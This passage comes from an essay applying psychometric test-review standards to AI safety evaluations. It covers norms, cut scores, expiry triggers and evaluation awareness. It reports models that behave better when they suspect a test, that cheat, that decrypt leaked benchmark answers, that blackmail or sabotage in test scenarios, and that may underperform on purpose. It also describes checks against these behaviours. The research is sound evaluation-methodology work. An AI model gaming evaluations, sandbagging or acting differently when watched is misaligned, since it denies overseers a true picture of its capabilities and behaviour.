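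Cizek objects that a test's consequences are not evidence of what its scores mean. A graduation exam that makes students drop out may still measure biology well. He allows an exception when the consequences expose a flaw in the test. In one experiment, for example, women packed golf balls faster than men, but only because the assembly line was so close that people with longer arms had no room to move.

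Messick counts consequences as validity evidence but makes a similar distinction. Suppose a government blocks a useful model because of its hacking score. Critics should object to the policy if the score was right, but to the test if the grader counted failed attacks as successes. A reviewer who hears of a bad outcome should therefore check whether the score was right before lowering the test's rating.

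### Why low scores are weaker evidence

If the scoring works and the model had not seen the solutions, a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is strong evidence of the capability, because the model has done the tasks. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, since it can also result from poor elicitation, unrepresentative tasks or deliberate underperformance.

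An invented example shows the difference this makes. A reviewer thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks a certain hacking skill. If the model has the skill, the test brings it out 70% of the time. If it lacks the skill, it still gets a high score 5% of the time through luck or grading errors. By Bayes' rule:

P(skill | high score) = (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 93%

P(skill | low score) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 24%

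After a low score, there is still almost a one in four chance that the model has the skill. To lower this chance to 7%, the test would have to bring out the skill about 93% of the time, and evaluators rarely know that rate.

Low scores are more reassuring when a test is clearly easier than causing the harm. A model that can't answer basic questions about a laboratory protocol probably can't guide a novice through it. METR's researcher writes that companies could use biology tests this way until recently, because models did worse than experts. Now that models beat experts on most of these tests, the scores no longer provide this reassurance. They don't show that the models are dangerous in practice either, because high scores also need separate evidence linking capability to harm.

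Alignment evaluations have a similar asymmetry. One clear case of an agent hiding a mistake from its user shows that the agent can do this, but a thousand runs without such a case show only that it seldom does so in the scenarios the evaluators thought of.

### When the outcome is too rare to study

A school can check its reading test by comparing scores with whether hundreds of pupils struggle in class. A biosecurity test can't be checked this way, because calculating a correlation would require many AI-assisted epidemics, and even one would be a disaster. When there is no usable study comparing scores with the outcome (a criterion study), Messick advises relying more on evidence about what the test measures and how relevant that is to the outcome.

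In practice, reviewers have to use proxies, some of which are close to the real outcome. Software flaws are common and engineers can confirm them, so a hacking test's makers can compare its scores with the number of real flaws that models find. In biology, even the laboratory trial is a proxy, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials secretly, and never carried out the whole process.

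A reviewer should say whether each such difference probably makes the score too high or too low. The novices in the trial had free equipment and materials, which made them more successful than an isolated attacker would be. But they had only eight weeks of fixed sessions with mid-2025 models, which may have made them less successful than a determined attacker with a year to practise and a current model. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the trial's 5.2% is not an estimate of anyone's chance of making a biological weapon.

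## Checking norms, thresholds and expiry dates

A model solves 58% of the tasks in a hacking test, and a reviewer has confirmed that the score is precise and reflects skill at hacking. The developer still can't tell from the number alone whether to restrict the model. The review form from EFPA covers three ways of giving a score meaning:

- *Comparison with a group* (norm-referenced interpretation): Ana's 27 on the reading test is better than about 31% of eleven-year-olds.
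- *Expert judgement* (domain-referenced interpretation): teachers go through the questions and decide that a child who reads well enough to follow lessons would get at least 25.
- *A link to an outcome* (criterion-referenced interpretation): researchers find that pupils who score below 25 usually struggle with classroom texts.

The three can conflict. If reading ability declined across the country, a pupil who scored 24 might be above average and still read too poorly to follow lessons.

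A developer who claims only that a new model performs better than its predecessor doesn't need norms, thresholds or expiry dates. EFPA lets reviewers mark norms "not applicable" if a test serves only to rank people and its manual states this. A decision about whether to release a model needs at least one of the three.

### EFPA's guide figures

EFPA gives these guide figures for high-stakes decisions:

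| | Inadequate | Adequate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in each norm group | Under 300 | 300–399 | 400–999 | 1,000 or more |
| Judges who set a cut score | Under 5 | 5–9 | 10–14 | 15 or more |
| Agreement between judges | Below 0.60 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80 or more |
| Age of the norms | 20 years or more | 15–19 years | 10–14 years | Under 10 years |

Norm groups have to be large because decisions often depend on very high or very low scores. A group of 200 gives a precise average, but only about ten of its members are in the bottom 5%, so a cut score there would be based on very few people.

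The overall rating for norms is usually no higher than the lowest of the ratings for the norm group's size, representativeness and relevance. If judges set the cut score, the overall rating can never be higher than the rating for their agreement.

EFPA sets no minimum for how strongly a test must relate to an outcome, because the acceptable strength depends on the outcome. COTAN does set a minimum study size. According to Evers and colleagues, more than 200 people is sufficient and more than 300 is good. The laboratory trial of novices had 153 people, which would be too few to set a cut score under this rule.

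### People as the norm group

AI researchers often compare models with people, but they rarely describe the conditions under which the people worked. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images and text. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, meaning people's performance on the same tasks. Only one of the 49 stated a time limit, and only one stated the screen resolution. Under the STREAM standard, reports should state the time limit and the resources that people could use. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a model beat people who worked for an hour with reference books or people who had two minutes.

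Many baselines are also small. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of models' cognitive abilities, recruited 12 secondary-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. EFPA's minimum applies to each group separately, so all three groups are far too small to serve as norms for a high-stakes decision.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) had 420 online participants after excluding four who failed attention checks. But each person answered only about 18 questions, so far fewer people may have answered any given question. Participants could use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Their scores therefore describe people with some help from AI, and would probably change as the tools improve.

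A sample can give a stable average without being representative. *PICon* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI personas stay consistent, recruited 63 people through participants' contacts and stopped when the statistics stabilised. Adding more people from the same networks would probably not have changed the result much, but a broader sample might have, since Koreans were overrepresented.

One of the largest human baselines is for ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle-like games in which players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each game and received the same information as the models.

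ARC Prize reports that humans solved 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each game, usually out of about ten who tried. In the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. ARC Prize also removed or revised games that were too hard, and some very hard ones may have met the two-person requirement by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two out of ten testers will.

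ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how a player's move count compares with people's. ARC Prize first used the second-best tester's move count on each level as the standard, but switched to the median after launch because one lucky run could distort the comparison. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the median covers only people who completed the level. A model that matches it has therefore done better than a typical member of the public, who may not have finished.

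A random sample of the public, even one of 1,000 people, would be the wrong norm group for many safety evaluations. If the threat is a novice who gets help from a model, the reviewer needs to know how well novices perform without that help. If the threat is a model that replaces a scarce specialist, the reviewer should compare the model with specialists.

### Other models as the norm group

Evaluators can test other models quickly and give them the same tasks. But there are few leading models, many are related, and they are not a random sample of any population. A percentile among models depends on which ones the evaluator included, and adding weak models would raise the percentile of every strong one.

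A comparison with other models' scores also goes out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, four months after leading models had scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 18 other entries with ARC-AGI-3 scores from between June and 20 November, and ten of them scored higher than GPT-5.6.

Psychologists who norm children's tests can use *continuous norming*, which fits a curve through the scores of several age groups so that each group's norms draw on data from the others. Norms from eight groups of 70 children can then be about as accurate as norms calculated separately for eight groups of 200. An AI evaluator could similarly fit a curve through models' scores by release date and report how far a new model is ahead of the trend. But a new model is always released later than the models used to fit the curve, and EFPA rates norms that extrapolate beyond the observed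 range as inadequate.

Comparing a new model with a familiar one can still be informative. If the familiar model has been in wide use for a year without adding noticeably to cybercrime, it is mildly reassuring when a new model with the same safeguards gets an equal hacking score. The reassurance comes from the older model's record, so the reviewer should check how closely anyone has monitored that model's use.

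### Setting a cut score by expert judgement

When nobody can observe the outcome, experts can decide how high a score has to be. In the *Angoff method*, named after the American testing specialist William Angoff, they do this question by question:

1. The judges agree on a description of a borderline test taker, who only just meets the standard.
2. For each question, each judge estimates the probability that the borderline test taker would get it right.
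3. Each judge's estimates are added up to give that judge's cut score.
4. The average of these is the cut score of the test.

Suppose five security engineers judge a test with five hacking tasks. Their borderline test taker is the weakest model that would enable someone without hacking experience to attack a small power plant. These are their invented estimates:

| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Judge E | Average |
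|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Cut score | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The cut score is 2.9, so a model that solves three tasks is above it. Judges B and D would not have restricted the model until it solved four.

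EFPA's form lists several coefficients for agreement between judges. One of them, the intraclass correlation, is 0.79 for these estimates, which EFPA would call good. It is high mainly because the judges agree about which tasks are hard. They disagree about how capable the borderline model is, which affects the cut score more. A reviewer should therefore ask for each judge's cut score as well as the coefficient.

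The method is harder to apply to AI models than to people. Judges for a nursing exam have usually worked with many new nurses, some of them barely competent, but nobody has experience with a barely dangerous model. Judges may also assume that a model that fails an easy task will fail harder ones, an assumption that is less safe for models than for people. Judges could instead picture the least skilled human who could carry out the attack alone. Security engineers know more about such people than about barely dangerous models, though a model with the same score as that person may have different strengths.

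### How developers set their thresholds

AI developers' frontier safety policies describe which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. The 2025 policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI define these thresholds mostly in words. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, a model reaches one threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The fixed year is useful because without it, each new model would stay below the threshold as long as it was no more helpful than the previous one.

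Such a definition serves as the first Angoff step because it describes the borderline case. The three policies describe who inside the company takes part in decisions, but they don't disclose the later steps. None identifies a panel of judges who set the threshold, explains how to turn its wording into a cut score on a particular test, or reports how closely the judges agreed. A reviewer using EFPA's form would have to rate all three 0 for lack of information. Developers revise these policies often, so the reviewer should use the version in force at the time of the decision.

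A developer that weighs many kinds of evidence has good reason not to let one score decide a release automatically, because a cut score on one test would be falsely precise. But the developer still has to judge whether 58% is worrying, and it is easier to do this impartially before seeing the result. For full credit, STREAM requires a report to state whether the developer made that judgement beforehand. Where expert judgement replaces a human baseline, McCaslin and colleagues also ask how the developer obtained the experts' judgement.

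Ten judges could probably work through 40 tasks in a day. That is about 80 hours of work in total, less than the roughly 100 hours needed to review the test.

### How fast a score loses its meaning

Norms for people become outdated slowly, as education and society change, while AI evaluations can become outdated within months. According to EFPA, German reviewers expect evidence from the past eight years that norms are still suitable, and the Dutch committee adds a warning after 15 years and rejects norms after 20.

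*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that leading models scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.95% on 2 September. By late November, six entries in ARC Prize's results were above 96%. The human baseline was still accurate, since people had presumably not become worse at the games. But the test could no longer separate the best models, and nobody could cite it as evidence that people learn new games better than AI does.

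Part of the rise came from a different set-up. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. An adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The Decoder reports that in August OpenAI used these two features to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%, was better than Opus 5. ARC Prize replied that its standard set-up kept comparisons fair.

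Since September, ARC Prize has reported scores for both the standard and the adapted set-up. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, respectively. The gap was larger when the model used little reasoning, at 17.5% against 98.0%. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%.

The standard set-up is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the higher score matters more, because an attacker can choose whichever set-up works best. The adapted set-up is arguably also closer to the conditions the human testers had, since they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

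New versions of a test cause a simpler problem. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have reissued Humanity's Last Exam, their set of expert-level questions, as HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. A score of 60% on the original is not equivalent to 60% on HLE-Diamond. EFPA treats even recent norms as potentially inadequate if the test has changed substantially since its makers collected them.

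### Expiry triggers instead of years

A review of an AI evaluation should therefore name events that would end the validity of its conclusions. Three are especially important:

| Trigger | Possible rule | Conclusions that lapse | What would restore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The best model reaches 90% of the attainable score | Rankings of the best models, and claims that none has reached a higher level | Harder tasks |
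| New elicitation method | It raises a model's score by more than two standard errors | Claims that a model lacks the capability | New runs of every model still in use |
| Leak | Tasks or answers become public or enter training data | Claims that a high score reflects the capability | Unseen tasks of equal difficulty |

The numbers in these rules are starting points, and a reviewer could choose stricter ones for a test with more serious consequences. The ceiling must also account for faulty questions. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for most of the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. If no model can get credit on the faulty questions, the highest possible score is 57%, and the trigger would be about 51%.

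Each trigger affects only some conclusions. A new elicitation method casts doubt on low scores, but a model that has already solved the tasks still has the capability. If the tasks have leaked, high scores become doubtful, but a model that fails even though it may have seen the answers is still probably weak at the tasks.

Someone has to check whether a trigger has occurred. COTAN re-evaluates the norms of all tests once a year, and a test's makers can keep old norms by showing that scores have not changed. A review body for AI evaluations could run the same check after every major model release. If an evaluation's makers show on a sample of tasks that a new set-up barely improves results, the conclusions can stand.

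### What the Epoch Capabilities Index does

When a test reaches its ceiling, statistical linking can sometimes preserve the meaning of old scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on one scale even if they took different benchmarks. It uses item response theory, the family of methods that Barrett criticised, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of a model m on a benchmark b:

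score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. If they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose that an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, and that both it and a new one have a slope of 0.1:

1. Model X scores 73% on the old benchmark. By the formula, its capability is 140.
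2. X also takes the new benchmark and scores 50%, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 140.
3. Model Y takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%. Its capability is therefore 150.
4. Y would be expected to score 88% on the old benchmark, which it never took.

The comparison is possible because X was tested on both benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes together, using 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

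This approach works fairly well for describing general progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier version, and its capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' *time horizons* (the length of task they can complete). Linking could also connect Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Diamond if enough models were tested on both.

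Linking can't connect two tests if too few models have taken both. It also gives poor estimates of how difficult a new, very hard benchmark is. When every model scores close to zero, the formula fits the scores almost equally well across a wide range of difficulties, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks. In March, linking would have revealed little about how far models were from solving ARC-AGI-3.

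Linking also does not repair a faulty test. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can inflate a model's index score by optimising for certain benchmarks. The formula's slope is also always positive, which assumes that more capable models do better on every benchmark. The formula therefore does not suit an alignment evaluation such as the sycophancy test on which more capable models did worse.

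The index doesn't supply a cut score either. Epoch AI calls the index's absolute values "meaningless by themselves". According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie the scale to anything outside them, but this makes the result harder to interpret. A government could still ask experts to choose a value, such as 160, above which a model needs extra tests. It would then have to freeze one version of the index, since new data can shift a model's value even when the model's own results have not changed.

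A low value would not rule out a specific danger. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that required interpreting images. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their field. A model trained mainly on virology could therefore score well below 160 and still need a virology test with its own cut score.

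## When the test taker can recognise the test or be trained on it

The checks so far mostly depend on a test taker behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. Psychologists can't rely on this with people, because a patient claiming a disability pension may exaggerate symptoms and an applicant to the police may hide them.

### Faking, coaching and leaked questions in human testing

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a true-or-false questionnaire that clinicians have used since the 1940s to help diagnose mental illness. Its *validity scales* measure how someone is answering the questions. One scale counts denials of small faults that nearly everyone has, such as gossiping a little. Another counts answers that fewer than a tenth of the original norm group gave. People who exaggerate tend to give many of these rare answers, but so do some people who are very ill. A later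 scale therefore counts answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients.

These scales work fairly well against exaggeration. In 2003, Richard Rogers and colleagues combined 65 studies of feigning on the MMPI's second edition. On the later scale, feigners scored almost two standard deviations above genuine patients. But most of the feigners were volunteers who had been told to feign, and a real claimant has more at stake and more time to prepare.

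Checks for feigned memory loss often compare a person's score with what guessing would produce. An examiner shows someone 50 drawings, then asks them to pick each one out of a pair. A person with no memory of the drawings would get about 25 right by guessing, and would get 17 or fewer only 1.6% of the time. Someone who scores 15 has therefore very probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. Few people who feign memory loss score this low, so examiners usually set the cut score well above chance, at a level that most patients with real memory problems still reach.

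Scales for *socially desirable answering*, in which people describe themselves too favourably, have a weaker record. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss found in 1996 that correcting personality scores for it did not improve predictions of job performance. One reason is that calm, conscientious people do have fewer faults to admit. In 2010, Robert McGrath and colleagues found only 41 studies of whether users can rely on such indicators to decide when to distrust a score. The studies gave weak support for using the indicators in personality assessment or at work.

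Test takers can also prepare. Rogers and two colleagues reported in 1993 that people who learned how the MMPI's validity scales work evaded detection more often than people who studied only the illness they were feigning. Coaching for ability tests usually raises scores only slightly, perhaps by 30 points on the SAT's 1,600-point scale. Leaked questions are a bigger problem. In 1994, a coaching company sent employees to take the new computerised GRE, a graduate admissions exam, and they memorised so many questions that the publisher temporarily cut back its testing schedule.

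### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured it by asking nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from evaluations and which came from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best result as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts.

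Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer evaluations and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. However, the results depend heavily on the method. Using the same questions for every model, instead of the ones that worked best for each, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11% of the variation in the ratings. A reviewer should therefore not compare awareness rates from studies that used different methods.

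Recognising a test when asked differs from suspecting one unprompted, and the rates of the two can move in opposite directions. When UK AISI questioned two Claude models after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. But Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that the share of interactions in which the model spontaneously mentioned a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who reported only the rate of spontaneous mentions would seem to have reduced the problem.

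Researchers hope to detect a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested from its internal activity, but the methods are not yet dependable. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as an evaluation, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the model's internal state reliably predicted the symbol. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that internal signals in six open models distinguished tests from real conversations fairly well overall, but barely correlated (below 0.19) with whether the model mentioned a test on a given prompt.

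Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated the tools and message format of a real coding assistant. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could pick out the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research still looked like tests. Souly and colleagues note that this suspicion may be unavoidable, because models seldom meet such situations in real use. The suspicion matters less if the same task would make the model equally suspicious after release.

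### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test and behaves as usual causes no problem, so the reviewer mainly needs to know the effect on behaviour. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' handling of warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong objective moved its success rate substantially up or down.
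- *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined what kind of test a model, Qwen3-32B, thought it was taking. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it suspected a safety test.
- *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.
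- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%.

The last result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on a single task. But it could explain why Fable 5.2 cheated much less than Opus 5.5 on the benchmark, even though it lied and exploited weak graders about as often elsewhere. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on the whole benchmark, while Opus 5.5, the next-best model, cheated in about 30%. A user who saw only the benchmark would conclude that Fable 5.2 was much more honest.

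These results fit together if a model's behaviour depends more on what it infers the test rewards than on whether it identifies the situation as a test. Awareness of the test can then raise or lower a safety score. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may behave better for the test, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because the request seems to have no real consequences. A reviewer therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed number of points from every safety score.

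The rate at which a model says it suspects a test resembles a validity scale, like the scales for socially desirable answering that have disappointed psychologists. Their experience suggests that the rate is useful only if it helps users judge when to distrust the result. Comparing the runs in which a model mentions a test with the rest is a weak check, because the most contrived scenarios may also be the ones where good behaviour is easiest. A better check is to run the same scenarios with and without cues that suggest a test, assigning the cues at random, and to report the difference in behaviour.

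Developers do not always publish this difference. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little information about how much awareness of a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's interpretability tools linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

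### Deliberate underperformance and leaked tasks

On a dangerous-capability evaluation, the worrying kind of faking is deliberately scoring low. Researchers have shown that language models can do this while scoring normally on other tests, but this doesn't mean that released models commonly do.

The psychologists' guessing check also works for models. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that scores far below 25% probably knows many of the answers. A model that underperforms more subtly would pass this check, just as careful human fakers do. Developers can also train a copy of the model on a few similar tasks, which examiners of people cannot do. If the copy's score jumps, the model probably had the ability already.

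Leaked tasks distort scores in the other direction. A pupil has to find and memorise stolen questions, but a model may be trained on them unintentionally. An agent with web access can also find answers during the test. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, have leaked through papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

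The standard check is a set of *held-out variants*, new tasks of the same kind that neither the model nor its developer has seen. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 published tasks but only 62 of 100 new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) = 0.063, so the gap of 0.18 is nearly three standard errors. The new tasks might just be harder. An older model, trained before the test existed, can help settle this. If it solves 50 of the published tasks and 49 of the new ones, the newer model was probably trained on some of the published tasks.

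Held-out variants don't help if a model has learned how this type of test works in general. It may have learned what evaluators look for, like the people who studied the MMPI's validity scales. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes that developers remove descriptions of specific evaluations and oversight methods from training data. The argument is mostly conceptual, and Cam's group is still running experiments on it.

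### Training on the behaviour being tested

Developers can also train a model directly on the behaviour that an evaluation measures. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how this affects what the score means. They started from Claude Sonnet 4. In three fictional scenarios, this model could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of runs on average.

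The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained copies of the model on responses that avoided the bad option. For comparison, they trained another copy on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
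| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models look equally safe on this test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much broader range of behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment, while the advice-trained model had the best overall result. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the test.

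The experiment covers one company's models, and models might also learn to pass the separate assessment. Still, the experiment shows that a reviewer can't interpret a score of 1% without knowing how the developer achieved it. Training on test-like cases can make matters worse, because it removes a warning sign without removing the problem. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training sensible for narrow faults, such as vulnerability to a particular jailbreak, but object to it when the test is supposed to represent something broader.

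### Do human tests fail, or does test review fail?

Some researchers conclude that psychological testing has little to offer here. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue against giving models personality and intelligence tests that psychologists made for people. Their argument has four steps:

1. Psychologists choose a test's questions and scoring by studying how a sample from a particular population answers, for example English-speaking adults.
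2. The score represents a trait because, in that population, the answers go together in a certain way and predict behaviour.
3. A language model does not belong to that population, so its answers may go together differently or predict nothing.
4. Until someone checks this, nobody can interpret the model's score as a human's.

The property to check is *measurement invariance*. It requires that test takers with the same level of a trait have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

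P(answer | trait level, group) = P(answer | trait level)

Sühr and colleagues show how a test can mislead without it. Suppose a model answers "strongly agree" to every question on a personality test. Half the questions are reverse-scored, so "I am outgoing" earns 5 points and "I am quiet" earns 1, for an average of 3. Human averages on the test's five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66. The model's scores therefore look fairly typical of a person, even though its answers contradict each other.

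Other researchers want to keep psychometric methods but replace the human tests. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) agree that human tests may be unreliable or invalid for AI. They propose to identify constructs that explain how AI systems behave, write tasks to measure them, and check the reliability and validity of the results. As an example, they cite an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks that found three underlying factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. They also expect such constructs to predict performance on untested tasks. That is too optimistic without evidence for each construct, since even refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench did not reflect a single tendency.

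*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a method made for AI. The instrument tests whether a model's tendencies, such as its willingness to accept being stopped, have changed. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. Kaplan then trained models on medical advice containing known shares of harmful advice, and checked whether the instrument detected the resulting shift. It could detect changes of a few percentage points, at least in two small open models. Psychologists can't check a questionnaire this way, because they can't make people more dishonest by known amounts.

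The claim that human tests fail on models is mostly right, at least until someone demonstrates invariance, but that doesn't mean the discipline of reviewing tests fails too. A COTAN rater has to ask whom a test is for. The rater would reject a personality test for adults if someone gave it to six-year-olds without new evidence, and would reject giving it to a language model for the same reason. Sühr and colleagues themselves suggest the professional Standards as a blueprint for AI testing.

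Kaplan concedes that a model that behaves differently on test-like questions can invalidate any measurement of its behaviour. UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. A reviewer can point out this uncertainty but can't resolve it by judging the test more carefully.

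### Which system took the test?

Ana is the same pupil when she takes the reading test and when she sits in class. But the name "Claude" or "ChatGPT" can refer to many combinations of weights, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and safeguards. Sühr and colleagues ask whether a model should count as an individual or a population, since different prompts can make it act like different people.

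A single setting can change a test's result. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. The model behaved no worse than one trained on correct advice when it reasoned before answering, but with reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice in its training rose. Users often switch reasoning off to save money, so a test with reasoning on would not show how the system they use behaves.

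How people access a model also matters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large differences between OpenAI's chat interface and its programming interface, although the company presents the models behind them as the same or nearly the same. Most evaluators use the programming interface because it is easier to automate, while most of the public uses the chat interface.

Companies also change their systems without changing the name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots every day. Claude Opus 5 answered much more neutrally on five days in the week before its successor's release, and Mistral's answers changed when its chat interface did. The questions were about politics, but a safety evaluation run on one of those days could have been affected too. Announced updates can also have large effects.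 *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on some extreme topics the last one tried to persuade users about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones.

Companies sometimes test one product and draw conclusions about another. In June 2026, Anthropic assessed the alignment of Claude Mythos 5 and inferred that Claude Fable 5 would be similar because both use the same underlying model. This inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, but weaker for behaviour that depends on safeguards, which differ between the two.

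The reviewer should therefore treat the whole configuration as the test taker and ask which parts could change without affecting the conclusion. The answer depends on the use. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a dangerous-capability evaluation should test the model without safeguards, since attackers can remove them. An alignment evaluation of a customer service agent should use the system prompt, tools and reasoning setting that customers will get.

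### Questions for the review form

Each of these differences adds a question to the form that reviewers use for human tests:

| Problem | Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | How often does the model suspect a test? | The rate of stated suspicion and, separately, the recognition rate when asked, with the method for each |
| Changed behaviour | Do results depend on that suspicion? | Results for the same scenarios with and without test cues, and with different apparent objectives |
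| Underperformance | Could a low score be deliberate? | A check for scores below chance, and results after brief training on similar tasks |
| Leaked tasks | Does the score hold on unseen tasks? | Results on held-out variants, with an older model as a check on difficulty |
| Targeted training | What did the developer train on? | A signed declaration covering the tasks, similar cases and published descriptions of the test, and whether the developer used the score to choose between versions |
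| Identity | Which system took the test? | Version, date, interface, system prompt, tools, safeguards and reasoning setting, with any differences from the released product |
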